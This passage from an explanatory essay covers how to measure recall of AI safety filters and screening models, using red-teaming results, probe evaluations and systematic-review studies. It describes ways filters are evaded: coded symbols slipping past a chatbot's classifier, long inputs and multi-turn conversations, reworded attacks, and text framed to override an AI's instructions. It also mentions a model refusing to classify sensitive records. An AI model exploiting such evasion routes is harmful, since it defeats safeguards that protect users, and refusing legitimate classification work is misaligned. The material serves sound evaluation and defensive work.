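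Using stages that make different mistakes also improved detection. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, in which testers try to break the safeguards, a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores let fewer harmful answers through than either alone. It also did better than a pair of ordinary classifiers, whose scores correlated more with each other than the probe's did with the classifier's. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, so the result slightly overstates how well the combination works, but weighting the probe and classifier equally did almost as well.

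The deployed system keeps this average, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. A low classifier score therefore doesn't automatically clear an exchange with a high probe score, as it would if both had to flag the exchange separately, but it can clear one with a marginal probe score. Exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate get no second check.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. After 30 hours, they found its one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got more than five of eight weapons-related questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got all eight answered at that level. This is encouraging, but a single weakness supports only a loose estimate of how often such weaknesses occur. Testers would find at most one in that many attempts about 12% of the time if the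 final system were no stronger than the oldest design, and about half the time if it only matched the earlier cascade. The testers were also searching for failures, so their success rate does not measure the filter's miss rate (one minus recall).

### What a second model throws away

A second stage reduces false alarms by overruling flags, but it also overrules some correct ones. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this loss in security monitoring, where software watches a company's computers for intrusions. Over two days in a simulated company, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks. A language model then read each alert and could close it before any analyst saw it.

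| What happens to the alerts | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| All go to analysts | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite may close them | 2.7 | 17 |
| The same model, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 may close them | 3.3 | 12 |

The two models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. Precision rose from 0.57 to 0.88 with either model, but recall over all 73 attacks fell from 0.53 to 0.30 with flash-lite and 0.37 with Gemini 4, a loss that a team tracking only precision would have missed. More than half the incoming alerts were correct, a much higher share than the second stage of an output filter would receive.

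Under the limits in the third row, the model could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. These limits recovered six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had dismissed.

Canale then built a complete system that sent high-risk alerts directly to analysts, bypassing the model. The detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks across three simulations. Of these, 102 reached analysts this way, and Gemini 4 caused none of the other 25 to be missed, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, the model caused four attacks to be missed. It had also closed many correct alerts in the first three, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that reached analysts. An output filter has similar protection against someone who needs dozens of dangerous answers, but much less if one answer is enough.

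Training can push a second stage towards closing too much. Canale trained a small model with rewards for good decisions, and in all six runs it wrongly closed more alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack than before, 43% to 86% of them compared with 36%. The reward for a correct "false alarm" verdict was 1, while sending a false alarm to review earned nothing. Closing a real attack cost 1, and sending it to review earned 0.5. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing has the higher expected reward when

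(1 − *p*) − *p* > 0.5*p*, that is, when *p* < 0.4

By the cost rule for thresholds, a 40% threshold treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Canale offers the reward as a possible explanation but could not test it directly, and a heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results. Whatever the explanation, if an operator of any cascade sets the first stage to flag anything with a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, a second stage that clears anything below 40% will undo that choice.

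### Excluding only when the models agree

Another way to protect correct flags is to let models discard an item only when they all agree. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) tested this rule on systematic reviews in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*. GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet each judged every abstract. The team accepted a decision to include or exclude an abstract only if all three models agreed, and people decided the rest.

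In the team's own review, the three models agreed on about 82% of 2,499 records. Among the records on which the reviewers had reached consensus, the models unanimously excluded one of 50 relevant papers. Across all the records on which the models agreed, they excluded two of 237 relevant papers, including that one. The workflow needed 1,458 human decisions instead of 5,028. These results somewhat overstate the workflow's performance, because the team had revised its prompt 22 times using the consensus records, and a single reviewer supplied the reference standard for most of the others.

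Unanimity does not protect against a mistake that all the models make. In two data sets from earlier studies, recall on the agreed records was only 0.85 and 0.88. Hilkenmeier and colleagues propose testing the method on a small sample before relying on it, and suggest stopping if the F1 score is below 0.9 or Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with people, is below 0.8. On their full results, both of those data sets would pass this test, while a third, in which the models missed nothing, would fail because of its false alarms. An operator that adopts such a test should base its stopping rule on recall.

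Sending disagreements to people also works only at the scale of a review. Across the six data sets, the models disagreed on 15% to 43% of the records. At ten million outputs a day, even 15% would require 1.5 million human decisions daily, so most disagreements would have to go to another model. A smaller practical problem is that Gemini refused to classify 15 records that contained sensitive terms. Such material will reach an output filter all the time, so the safe default is to count a refusal as a flag.

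### People at the end of the queue

In the running example, one in every 57 outputs flagged by the strict filter is dangerous, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, where people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

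In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues concluded that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand more evidence before reporting one, even though they can still tell targets from other objects. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold afterwards. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) attributed much of the effect to haste, since in their experiment most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct a response they had just given.

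The effect also appears in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added known cases to a hospital's routine breast cancer screening. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during routine screening, but only 12% of them in a session where half the cases were positive.

If the strict filter's reviewers also missed 30%, the recall of filter and reviewers together would fall from 0.90 to 0.63. Reading conversations is a different task from searching images, so the real loss could be smaller or larger. It still matters when choosing a threshold, because a filter that flags more outputs catches more of the dangerous ones but makes them rarer in the queue, so reviewers may overlook more of them. Placing a second model before the reviewers makes dangerous outputs more common in the queue, but the model discards some of them.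 Operators can also add known dangerous examples to the queue, much as airports project artificial weapons into X-ray images of luggage. This keeps targets from becoming too rare and shows whether reviewers are still alert.

Frequent false alarms also teach people to dismiss warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug-safety warnings in hospital ordering systems and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many overrides were reasonable because the warnings were irrelevant, but a clinician who has dismissed twenty irrelevant warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it properly. Competition for attention gets worse as the monitored organization grows. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger and kept the limit at ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks found by one detection system fell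 from 62% to 32%.

Reviewing flagged conversations also reduces users' privacy, a problem that teams that screen abstracts don't face because abstracts are public. Reviewers of the strict filter's flags would read about 5,000 harmless conversations every day. A filter for self-harm or biology would select many of them because they touch on someone's health or unpublished research.

Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not retain their data. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI manually reviews cybersecurity cases only on services without such an agreement. On services with one, classifiers automatically block high-risk messages unless the user belongs to the vetted programme. These agreements also mean that OpenAI can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a GPT-6 Astra conversation. A person is therefore least likely to notice and correct a false alarm for the customers with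 the strongest privacy protection, so a filter needs higher precision before it blocks their messages.

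## Measuring recall when positives are few and unflagged items go unread

Recall is harder to measure than flag rate or precision because it also depends on the dangerous outputs the filter missed, which are rare and nobody has read. The strict filter's recall of 0.90 in the running example is only an assumption.

### What a perfect score supports

If a screener's true recall is r and its errors are independent, the chance that it finds all n positives in a test is rⁿ. A screener with a recall of only 70% would therefore get a perfect score on eight positives about 6% of the time. The lower bound on recall is the value at which a perfect score becomes too unlikely to believe. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so after a perfect score:

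lower bound = 0.025^(1/n)

For eight positives the bound is about 63%. For 271, the number of eligible papers in the 23 Cochrane reviews, it is 98.6%.

Tests with very few positives are common. *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared five models on 500 records drawn at random from a review of urban green space and mental health in low- and middle-income countries. The reviewers had kept eight of the 500 after reading titles and abstracts. The exact intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

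| Model | Found, of 8 | Recall | Exact 95% interval | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 100% | 63–100% | 14.2% | 86.0% |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 100% | 63–100% | 30.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 87.5% | 47–99.7% | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 87.5% | 47–99.7% | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 37.5% | 9–76% | 2.0% | 97.0% |

The paper's own intervals use Wilson's approximation and are a little narrower, starting at 67.6% for a perfect score. With either method, the study is weak evidence for ranking the models by recall. Gemini found every relevant paper that DeepSeek found, plus five more. If the two were equally good at finding relevant papers, five disagreements would all favour the same model one time in 16. The differences in false alarms are much more certain because they rest on 492 irrelevant records. The researchers also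 revised their prompt after looking at results on the same 500 records, so they warn that performance on new records may be slightly worse.

An operator that only wants to show a minimum recall can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the lower end. This table shows how many positives the test needs with this bound.

| Recall to show | Positives needed with no misses | Positives needed with one miss |
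|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a paper on software that sorts documents for lawsuits, gives the same minimum of 14 positives for a recall of 80%. A recall of 99% requires 299, and the Cochrane papers, one of the larger collections in this field, fall 28 short. If one output in 100,000 is dangerous, an operator would have to read about 30 million random outputs to find 299 positives.

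### When pooled results look too certain

These bounds assume that each positive has the same chance of being missed, independently of the others. Papers from one review share its eligibility criteria, so a screener that misreads a criterion can miss several of them. In the green-space review, Claude 3.5 Sonnet excluded a relevant study because it mistook Serbia for a high-income country. It would probably have excluded any other Serbian study for the same reason.

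Pooling makes the interval too narrow when miss rates differ between reviews and the reader wants to know how the screener will do on a new one. They can differ a great deal, as they did in the software engineering benchmark. Survey statisticians adjust for such clustering by shrinking the sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of positives per review, and ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a review are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all found or all missed). The 23 Cochrane reviews had about 12 eligible papers each. If ρ were 0.1, the 271 papers would give as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the lower bound on recall after a perfect score would fall from 98.6% to 97.2%. If ρ were 1, there would be only 23 independent observations, and the bound would be 85%.

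The majority vote that found all 80 eligible papers in three reviews is more exposed to this problem. The lower bound on its recall is 95.5% if the papers are independent but 29% if each review counts as one trial. The correct bound is somewhere in between, and three reviews are too few to estimate ρ.

### Items that nobody checks

Researchers can calculate recall only from known positives, and in many screening systems people look closely only at what the screener flagged. This distorts the recall estimate, a problem called partial verification bias. In the extreme case, when nobody checks what a single screener excludes, every known positive is one it caught, so its measured recall is always 100%.

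Figalová and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in their own study, published in August 2026. Their review of how people interpret one another's gaze had 1,131 records left after a quick screen of titles. Four workflows then screened these records: the lead reviewer, a team of four assistants, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The researchers tried to obtain the full paper for each of the 922 records that at least one workflow kept. They could not get 63 of the papers, and the lead reviewer read the other 859 and judged 316 eligible.

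The best workflows found 82% to 84% of those 316 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers ran later for comparison, had the highest recall at 83.9%, but it kept 57% of all records. The lead reviewer, the assistants and GPT-5.4 kept 42% to 45%.

Figalová and colleagues call these figures "operational recall" because nobody read the 209 papers that all four workflows had excluded. A later GPT-5.4 run, which worked through the records ten at a time, kept 13 of the 209. The researchers looked at these 13 abstracts again and found 11 clearly out of scope, but the other two would have needed a full reading. If a tenth of the 209 were eligible, the lead reviewer's recall would be 78% instead of 83%.

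The overlap between screeners gives a rough estimate of how many eligible papers they all missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The lead reviewer and the assistants both kept 212 of the eligible papers, the lead reviewer alone kept 50, and the assistants alone kept 48. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 11 eligible papers (50 × 48 / 212). The two models found six, which would leave about five undiscovered. The real number may well be higher, because everyone tends to miss a paper with a vague abstract. An operator could compare two filters in this way, but an attack that gets past both would not appear in either count.

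Measured recall also varies less from run to run than the individual decisions do. Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same files and instructions on two consecutive days. Recall was 82.6% and then 82.9%, but the runs disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible. The first run kept 14 of those 29, and the second kept the other 15. If verdicts were equally unstable in a test with eight positives, the verdict on at least one positive would change between runs about half the time.

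An output filter is close to the extreme case if nothing checks what its first stage lets through, as in Anthropic's cascade. In the running example, reviewers who read every flagged output would confirm up to 90 dangerous ones a day, and that number would be the same whether the filter had missed 10 others or 10,000.

### Reading a sample of the unflagged

The obvious remedy is to read some of the items the screener let through. In legal document review, this is called an elusion test. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

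In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues (2025) used such a sample for a RAND-led review of opioid policy. GPT-4 excluded 41,742 of 43,480 records. Two people read 100 randomly chosen exclusions and found no mistakes. The 95% interval for the rate of wrong exclusions was 0% to 4%, well below the 10% limit the team had set.

This limit applies to the share of exclusions that are wrong, which can be tiny even when the screener has missed most of the relevant papers. Rubinstein and colleagues checked the 1,738 records that GPT-4 had kept and found 608 worth further review. Recall is therefore:

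recall = 608 / (608 + share of exclusions that are wrong × 41,742)

| Share of exclusions that are wrong | Relevant papers missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | about 33 | 95% |
| 1% | about 417 | 59% |
| 4% (top of the interval) | about 1,670 | 27% |
| 10% (the team's limit) | about 4,174 | 13% |

Almost any screener would have met a limit of 10%. If fewer than a tenth of the records are relevant, even a program that excludes every record will meet it.

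This doesn't show that GPT-4's recall was low. In an earlier trial, the team found one wrong exclusion in a sample of 150. The same rate in the full database would mean about 280 missed papers and a recall of 69%, but a single error is weak evidence, and the team adjusted its criteria afterwards. To show a recall of at least 95%, the reviewers would have needed to read about 3,900 exclusions without finding a relevant paper. At the 20 seconds each that Rubinstein and colleagues assume, this would take 22 hours, compared with about 230 hours for all the exclusions. They acknowledge that their error rate may be less acceptable in a review that needs every eligible study.

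In one content moderation study, the true recall is known. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million online comments that people had already labelled. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, and only 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic, so it too would have met a 10% limit, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret this as precision and recall.

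Lawyers have often used a sample of 2,399 documents, which is large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that a sample of about this size gives only a coarse estimate of recall, which may reveal a major failure but "cannot guarantee success". How much the sample reveals about recall depends on how many items went unread. If the RAND team had read 2,399 exclusions and found no relevant papers, it could have been 95% confident that recall was at least 92%. If the operator in the running example read 2,399 unflagged outputs and found nothing dangerous, the filter could still be missing 12,500 dangerous outputs a day while catching 90, a recall of 0.7%.

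People who test their own systems also have a reason to keep the sample small. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that a small sample will often contain no misses and so give a misleading impression of perfect recall. Reporting a confidence interval corrects this, because the interval gets wider as the sample shrinks.

### Looking for one miss in a million

At a recall of 0.90, the strict filter misses ten of the day's 100 dangerous outputs. Almost ten million outputs go unflagged, so about one in a million of them is a miss. To have a 95% chance of finding a miss, reviewers would have to read about 3 million unflagged outputs. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, compared with 170 hours a day for reading the flagged outputs.

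Measuring the miss rate takes far more reading than finding one example. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within 20% requires about 96,000 random reads. For a rate of one in a million, the same formula gives about 96 million reads, or nearly ten days of the system's entire output. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) shows more generally that random sampling is impractical for estimating recall when positives are rare.

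Sampling by score reduces the labeling work, as it does when an operator estimates the base rate. Wei and colleagues sorted Reddit comments into bins by classifier score to estimate how many personal attacks moderators had left up, and needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than with random sampling. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people assign every label.

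Larger savings are possible. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined bins with extra sampling of items that a model's scores marked as likely errors. In most of their tests, the method was 1.4 to 9 times as efficient as random sampling. On a private data set with an error rate of 0.44%, it was 4.5 to 6.3 times as efficient. The gains depend on how well the scores predict errors. On a breast cancer data set where the scores predicted errors poorly, score-based sampling without the bins was slightly worse than random sampling.

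Suppose that eight of the strict filter's ten daily misses are among the 100,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores. One in 12,500 of those outputs is then a miss, and reviewers need to read only about 37,000 of them, spread over several days, for a 95% chance of seeing one. Random sampling would take 80 times as many reads. The other two misses are among the 9.9 million outputs with lower scores. If reviewers read another 37,000 of those and found nothing, there could still be 800 misses a day in that group, which would put recall at about 10%. Sampling by score is a good way to find misses just below the filter's threshold, but it gives little assurance about dangerous outputs with very low scores.

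In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe such a miss from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. One user had invented a code in which shapes, symbols and colours stood for self-harm and degrees of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not flag the messages, although the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

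A second model can look for positives that the first one scored low. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash four times each for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. Clinicians then read the 344 conversations that this judge had flagged and the safety classifier had not. They confirmed that the classifier had missed 80. Reading 344 conversations at random would have found one or two. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of the 80 anyway. The researchers tightened the judge's threshold for the second half of the audit because clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms.

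The method finds only what the second model flags. To test the judge, clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing any model's verdict. Six involved suicidal thinking or self-harm, and the judge had flagged all six, which gives an interval of 54% to 100% for its recall. No user at risk in the 600 conversations went without crisis resources, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% of conversations for such failures. But only 1% of the conversations involved risk, so a rate of 0.5% would mean failure in half of the conversations where a user was at risk. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size may not detect rare kinds of miss.

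The judge also flagged five of the 594 conversations without signs of risk, or 0.84%. If an operator ran a judge with that false positive rate on 3 million unflagged outputs, people would have to read about 25,000 of them, which would take 840 hours instead of the 100,000 needed to read them all. A large company could manage that as an occasional audit. The audit would probably find a few of the filter's misses if the judge recognised most of them, but finding none could mean either that the filter was good or that the judge missed the same kinds of outputs.

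### Planting known cases

An operator can measure recall without searching for rare positives by sending known dangerous exchanges through the filter and counting how many it flags. If the filter catches all of 299 planted exchanges, the result gives the same statistical support for a recall of at least 99% as catching all of 299 real ones would, and no one has to read unflagged traffic.

The result holds only for dangerous outputs like the planted ones. Suppose the planted cases resemble 80% of the dangerous outputs in real traffic, and the filter catches all of that kind but only half of the rest. Its recall in use is then 90%, no matter how many cases the operator plants. Clustering also weakens the evidence. If testers write 299 prompts by rewording ten attacks, the test may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, and the lower bound on recall could be as low as 74%.

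Stamatis and colleagues ran four published test sets and found that results can depend heavily on the choice of cases. In two of the sets, six general-purpose models handled almost every dangerous prompt safely. In another, the same models gave potentially harmful answers to between 18% and 52% of the prompts. These tests measured the models' own behaviour, but a filter's recall depends on the choice of cases in the same way. Test cases can also be harder than real ones, as they probably were for OpenAI's reasoning monitor.

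Researchers doing systematic reviews can test a screener's recall by planting real eligible papers from finished reviews, including papers that the screener would miss. An AI operator has few confirmed dangerous outputs, and some filter has already caught most of them. Reusing these as test cases over-represents the kinds of danger that filters recognise, so measured recall will be too high. Newly written attacks avoid that bias if the people who tune the filter have not seen them, but their variety is limited to what the testers can imagine.

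### Whose judgement counts as the truth

Recall also changes with the reference standard. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, tested GPT-4o on a living systematic review, which researchers keep updating as new studies appear. The review covered drugs that act on dopamine as a treatment for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. They compared the model's decisions with the records that people had kept after reading titles and abstracts, and also with the studies that remained after full-text reading.

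| Search | Found, of those people kept at first | Recall | Found, of those finally included | Recall | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 265 of 290 | 91% | 60 of 60 | 100% | 94% |
| First update | 1 of 1 | 100% | 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% |
| Second update | 7 of 12 | 58% | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% |

GPT-4o excluded 30 records that people wanted to read in full, and people later rejected all 30. Homiar and colleagues treat the final inclusions as the key measure, which is reasonable because a review loses nothing if a screener rejects an ineligible paper early. But this measure leaves far fewer positives, and the perfect scores in the two updates are based on three studies. Partial verification also remains a problem. If people had wrongly excluded an eligible paper on its abstract, nobody would have read it in full, and GPT-4o's decision to keep it would not have counted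 as correct.

With few positives, a single doubtful judgement can change the result. The one paper that GPT-4.1 missed in the green-space review was a study of Dhaka that the human reviewers had been unsure about and later excluded. Without it, GPT-4.1 would have found seven of seven relevant papers rather than seven of eight.

The person who decides which items count as positives may also be one of the screeners. In the study by Figalová and colleagues, seven eligible papers were each found by only one of the nine workflows and runs. Six of those were found by the lead reviewer, who had also decided alone which papers were eligible. The six finds may reflect greater expertise or one person making the same judgement twice.

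An operator measuring an output filter's recall might count an answer as positive if it breaks the written policy, or only if an expert thinks it would really help someone build a weapon. The second standard is closer to the harm the operator wants to prevent, but it requires scarce experts and leaves fewer positives to count.

Reader errors matter even more when reviewers search unflagged traffic. Suppose they read 3 million unflagged outputs, three of which are dangerous, and wrongly call one harmless output in 10,000 dangerous. They will report about 300 misses that are not real. If the operator accepted those reports, it would estimate the filter's recall at about 8% instead of 90%. A second reader can correct this with little work by checking the 300 reports. The opposite error is much harder to correct, because a dangerous output that a reader passes as harmless becomes one of millions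 that nobody will look at again. If readers overlooked 30% of dangerous outputs, as radiologists did with cancers in routine screening, they would have to read about 4.3 million outputs, not 3 million, to have the same chance of finding one miss.

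## Whether measured recall holds in use

A large test with careful judges can estimate recall precisely, but the estimate applies only to cases like those in the test. In use, recall can be lower because new kinds of case appear, because the test set never resembled real traffic, or because people learn what the filter misses and change their requests. Systematic reviews offer evidence about new cases and unrepresentative tests, but not about people who adapt, because researchers want reviewers to find their papers and have no reason to word their abstracts to evade screening.

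### New kinds of case

Every new review is a new kind of case for a screener, with its own criteria and literature. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) ran the same models on two psychiatric reviews. The smaller covered digital phenotyping, which tracks mental health through phones and wearable devices, and its final version included 63 of 821 records. The larger covered how many patients have early warning symptoms before psychosis, and its final version included 71 of 7,741.

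| Model | Recall, smaller review | False positive rate, smaller review | Recall, larger review | False positive rate, larger review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 63 of 63 (100%) | 21% | 57 of 71 (80%) | 8% |
| Gemini Flash | 62 of 63 (98%) | 23% | 15 of 71 (21%) | 0.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58 of 63 (92%) | 13% | 31 of 71 (44%) | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 57 of 63 (90%) | 11% | 37 of 71 (52%) | 2.5% |

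In the smaller review, the exact 95% interval for Gemini Flash's recall had a lower bound of 91%, but the model found only 21% of the eligible papers in the larger review. The interval was correct for papers like the 63 it was based on, but it couldn't be used to predict recall in the larger review.

All four models also flagged a smaller share of the ineligible papers in the larger review, so part of the loss in recall came from a stricter operating point that nobody had chosen. Godhwani and Benrimoh then reworded the larger review's criteria to favour inclusion. Recall for Grok 4 Fast rose from 44% to 85%, but its false positive rate rose from 2% to 25%. Both of these new rates were worse than its rates on the smaller review, so the model was also worse at telling eligible papers from ineligible ones in the larger review.

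Differences between the two sets of papers may explain this. Two thirds of the eligible papers in the larger review dated from before 2010, while three quarters of those in the smaller review appeared after 2020. Abstracts in the larger review were shorter, and most of its eligible papers were behind paywalls. A pair of models missed 30 of the 55 paywalled papers but only two of the 16 open ones. The open papers may have been in the models' training data, in which case the high recall on the smaller review partly reflects memorization. Older abstracts may also give less information, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. A filter's developers could likewise overestimate its recall if they test it on public collections of dangerous requests that were in the underlying model's training data.

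Grok 4 Fast alone found 31 of the 71 papers, and the total was still 31 when either Grok or GPT-5 nano could keep a paper. The second model received the first one's verdict before giving its own, which probably made their errors more alike.

A review team can measure a model's recall on its own records before relying on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) reports that, on a hand-labelled sample, Llama 3.3 had a recall of 67.5% and Llama 4 Scout 80%, and concludes that neither model should exclude papers without human checks. An operator can run the same test for a new product or user group, but only if it notices that the traffic has changed.

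### Long inputs and long conversations

Traffic can change in ways as simple as inputs getting longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes without any long inputs and set their thresholds on short ones. They then tested the probes on attacks in short inputs, in inputs of up to about a million tokens, and in conversations that became malicious over several turns. For comparison, they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the inputs.

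| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short inputs flagged | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Probe with sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

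The attention probe gives each token a score and a weight, then takes the weighted average of the scores over the whole input. In a very long input, a harmful passage contributes so little to this average that the probe usually misses it. The researchers instead averaged within windows of ten tokens and used the highest window average as the input's score. This cut the misses on long attacks from 88% to 3% without any long training data. Training on long inputs worked equally well but made training 22 times as expensive.

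A more extreme version used the highest-scoring single tokens instead of averages. It caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, presumably because a million tokens offer many chances for a stray high score.

The sliding windows helped much less with conversations. The improved probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, three times its miss rate on short ones, even though its training data included such conversations. A developer who fixes one kind of shift therefore can't assume the filter will handle another.

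An overall score can hide such failures. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one weighted figure, which was 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the probe with sliding windows. These figures differ by less than one percentage point, although one of the probes missed 88% of long attacks.

The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary inputs, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. One extra percentage point of ordinary false alarms thus counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. These weights can still fit a review team that worries more about misses, because they apply to rates and harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks. If one input in 100,000 were an attack, a single miss would count about 10,000 times as much as a single ordinary false alarm. False alarms fall more heavily on security professionals and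 students, since the probe with sliding windows flagged 6.7% of the short harmless questions about cybersecurity.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the case to Gemini 2.5 Flash otherwise. The cascade used Gemini for about 8% of cases and had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The test set contained many attacks and borderline questions, so the share sent to Gemini could differ on real traffic.

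All these rates are for users' inputs. The researchers left testing the probes on Gemini's answers to future work. An output filter that reads the whole conversation would also face long and multi-turn cases, but its miss rates on them could be quite different.

### Test sets unlike real traffic

A test can overstate recall even if traffic never changes, because its positives may be easier to catch than real ones. Real attacks are scarce, so developers often create more test cases by placing the same attack text in new surroundings. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined how this had affected the results of their own filter, CASCADE, which checks text from users and outside tools for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. Their test set had 5,000 records, 3,479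 of them malicious.

| Origin of the malicious records | Records | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 | 86.2% |
| Transformed | 1,708 | 97.0% |
| Synthetic | 830 | 99.9% |
| All, including 86 from smaller sources | 3,479 | 94.8% |

Nearly all the transformed and synthetic records consisted of another text inside one of five fixed frames. Four of the frames appeared only around malicious texts, and the fifth only around harmless ones. A rule based only on the frame would have caught 73% of the malicious records with no false alarms.

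Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could measure the effect directly because the same texts appeared with and without a frame. The filter flagged 86% of the malicious texts without a frame and 98% with one. It flagged 21% of the harmless texts without a frame and 3% with one. The frames therefore made both kinds of error look rarer. On distinct texts without frames, the filter had a recall of 85.8% and a false positive rate of 21.1%, compared with 94.8% and 11.7% on the whole test set. This lowered its likelihood ratio from about 8 to about 4.

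Recall on new attacks is probably lower than even 86%. The filter compares each text with a stored set of examples, and some of those examples were also in the test set. Among the original malicious records, recall was 92% for texts that matched a stored example and 83% for the others. The developers had also used the same collection of records while building the filter.

Reporting recall separately for the original and framed records at least lets an operator estimate recall on its own traffic. If it believed that nine tenths of real attacks resembled the original records and one tenth resembled the framed ones, it would expect a recall of about 87%.

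The audit also shows how much recall can depend on whether referrals count as catches. The 94.8% includes every malicious record that the filter referred to a person. In this configuration, the filter referred 68.5% of the 5,000 records and blocked only 51. If an operator had nobody to read the referrals and let them through, recall would be 0.8%.

Researchers can inflate measured recall by tuning a prompt on the same papers they use to test it. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* reports a pooled recall of 0.87 for three models screening papers for six reviews. After the researchers read the papers the models had missed and relaxed the criteria in the prompt, recall on the same reviews rose to 0.98.

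### People who adapt to the filter

Recall is an average over the kinds of dangerous request that people make, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a filter catches 99% of one kind and 20% of another. If the second kind makes up 1% of dangerous requests, overall recall is 98%. If people discover that the second kind gets through more often and it grows to half of the total, recall falls to about 60%, although the filter hasn't changed. The people who most want to get past a filter have the strongest reason to find its weak points, so recall measured on past requests can be a poor predictor of recall on future ones.

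Kramár and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they had a language model reword their short attacks. The probe with sliding windows missed 42% of the reworded attacks, compared with 8.6% of the short attacks in the main test. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the reworded attacks. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

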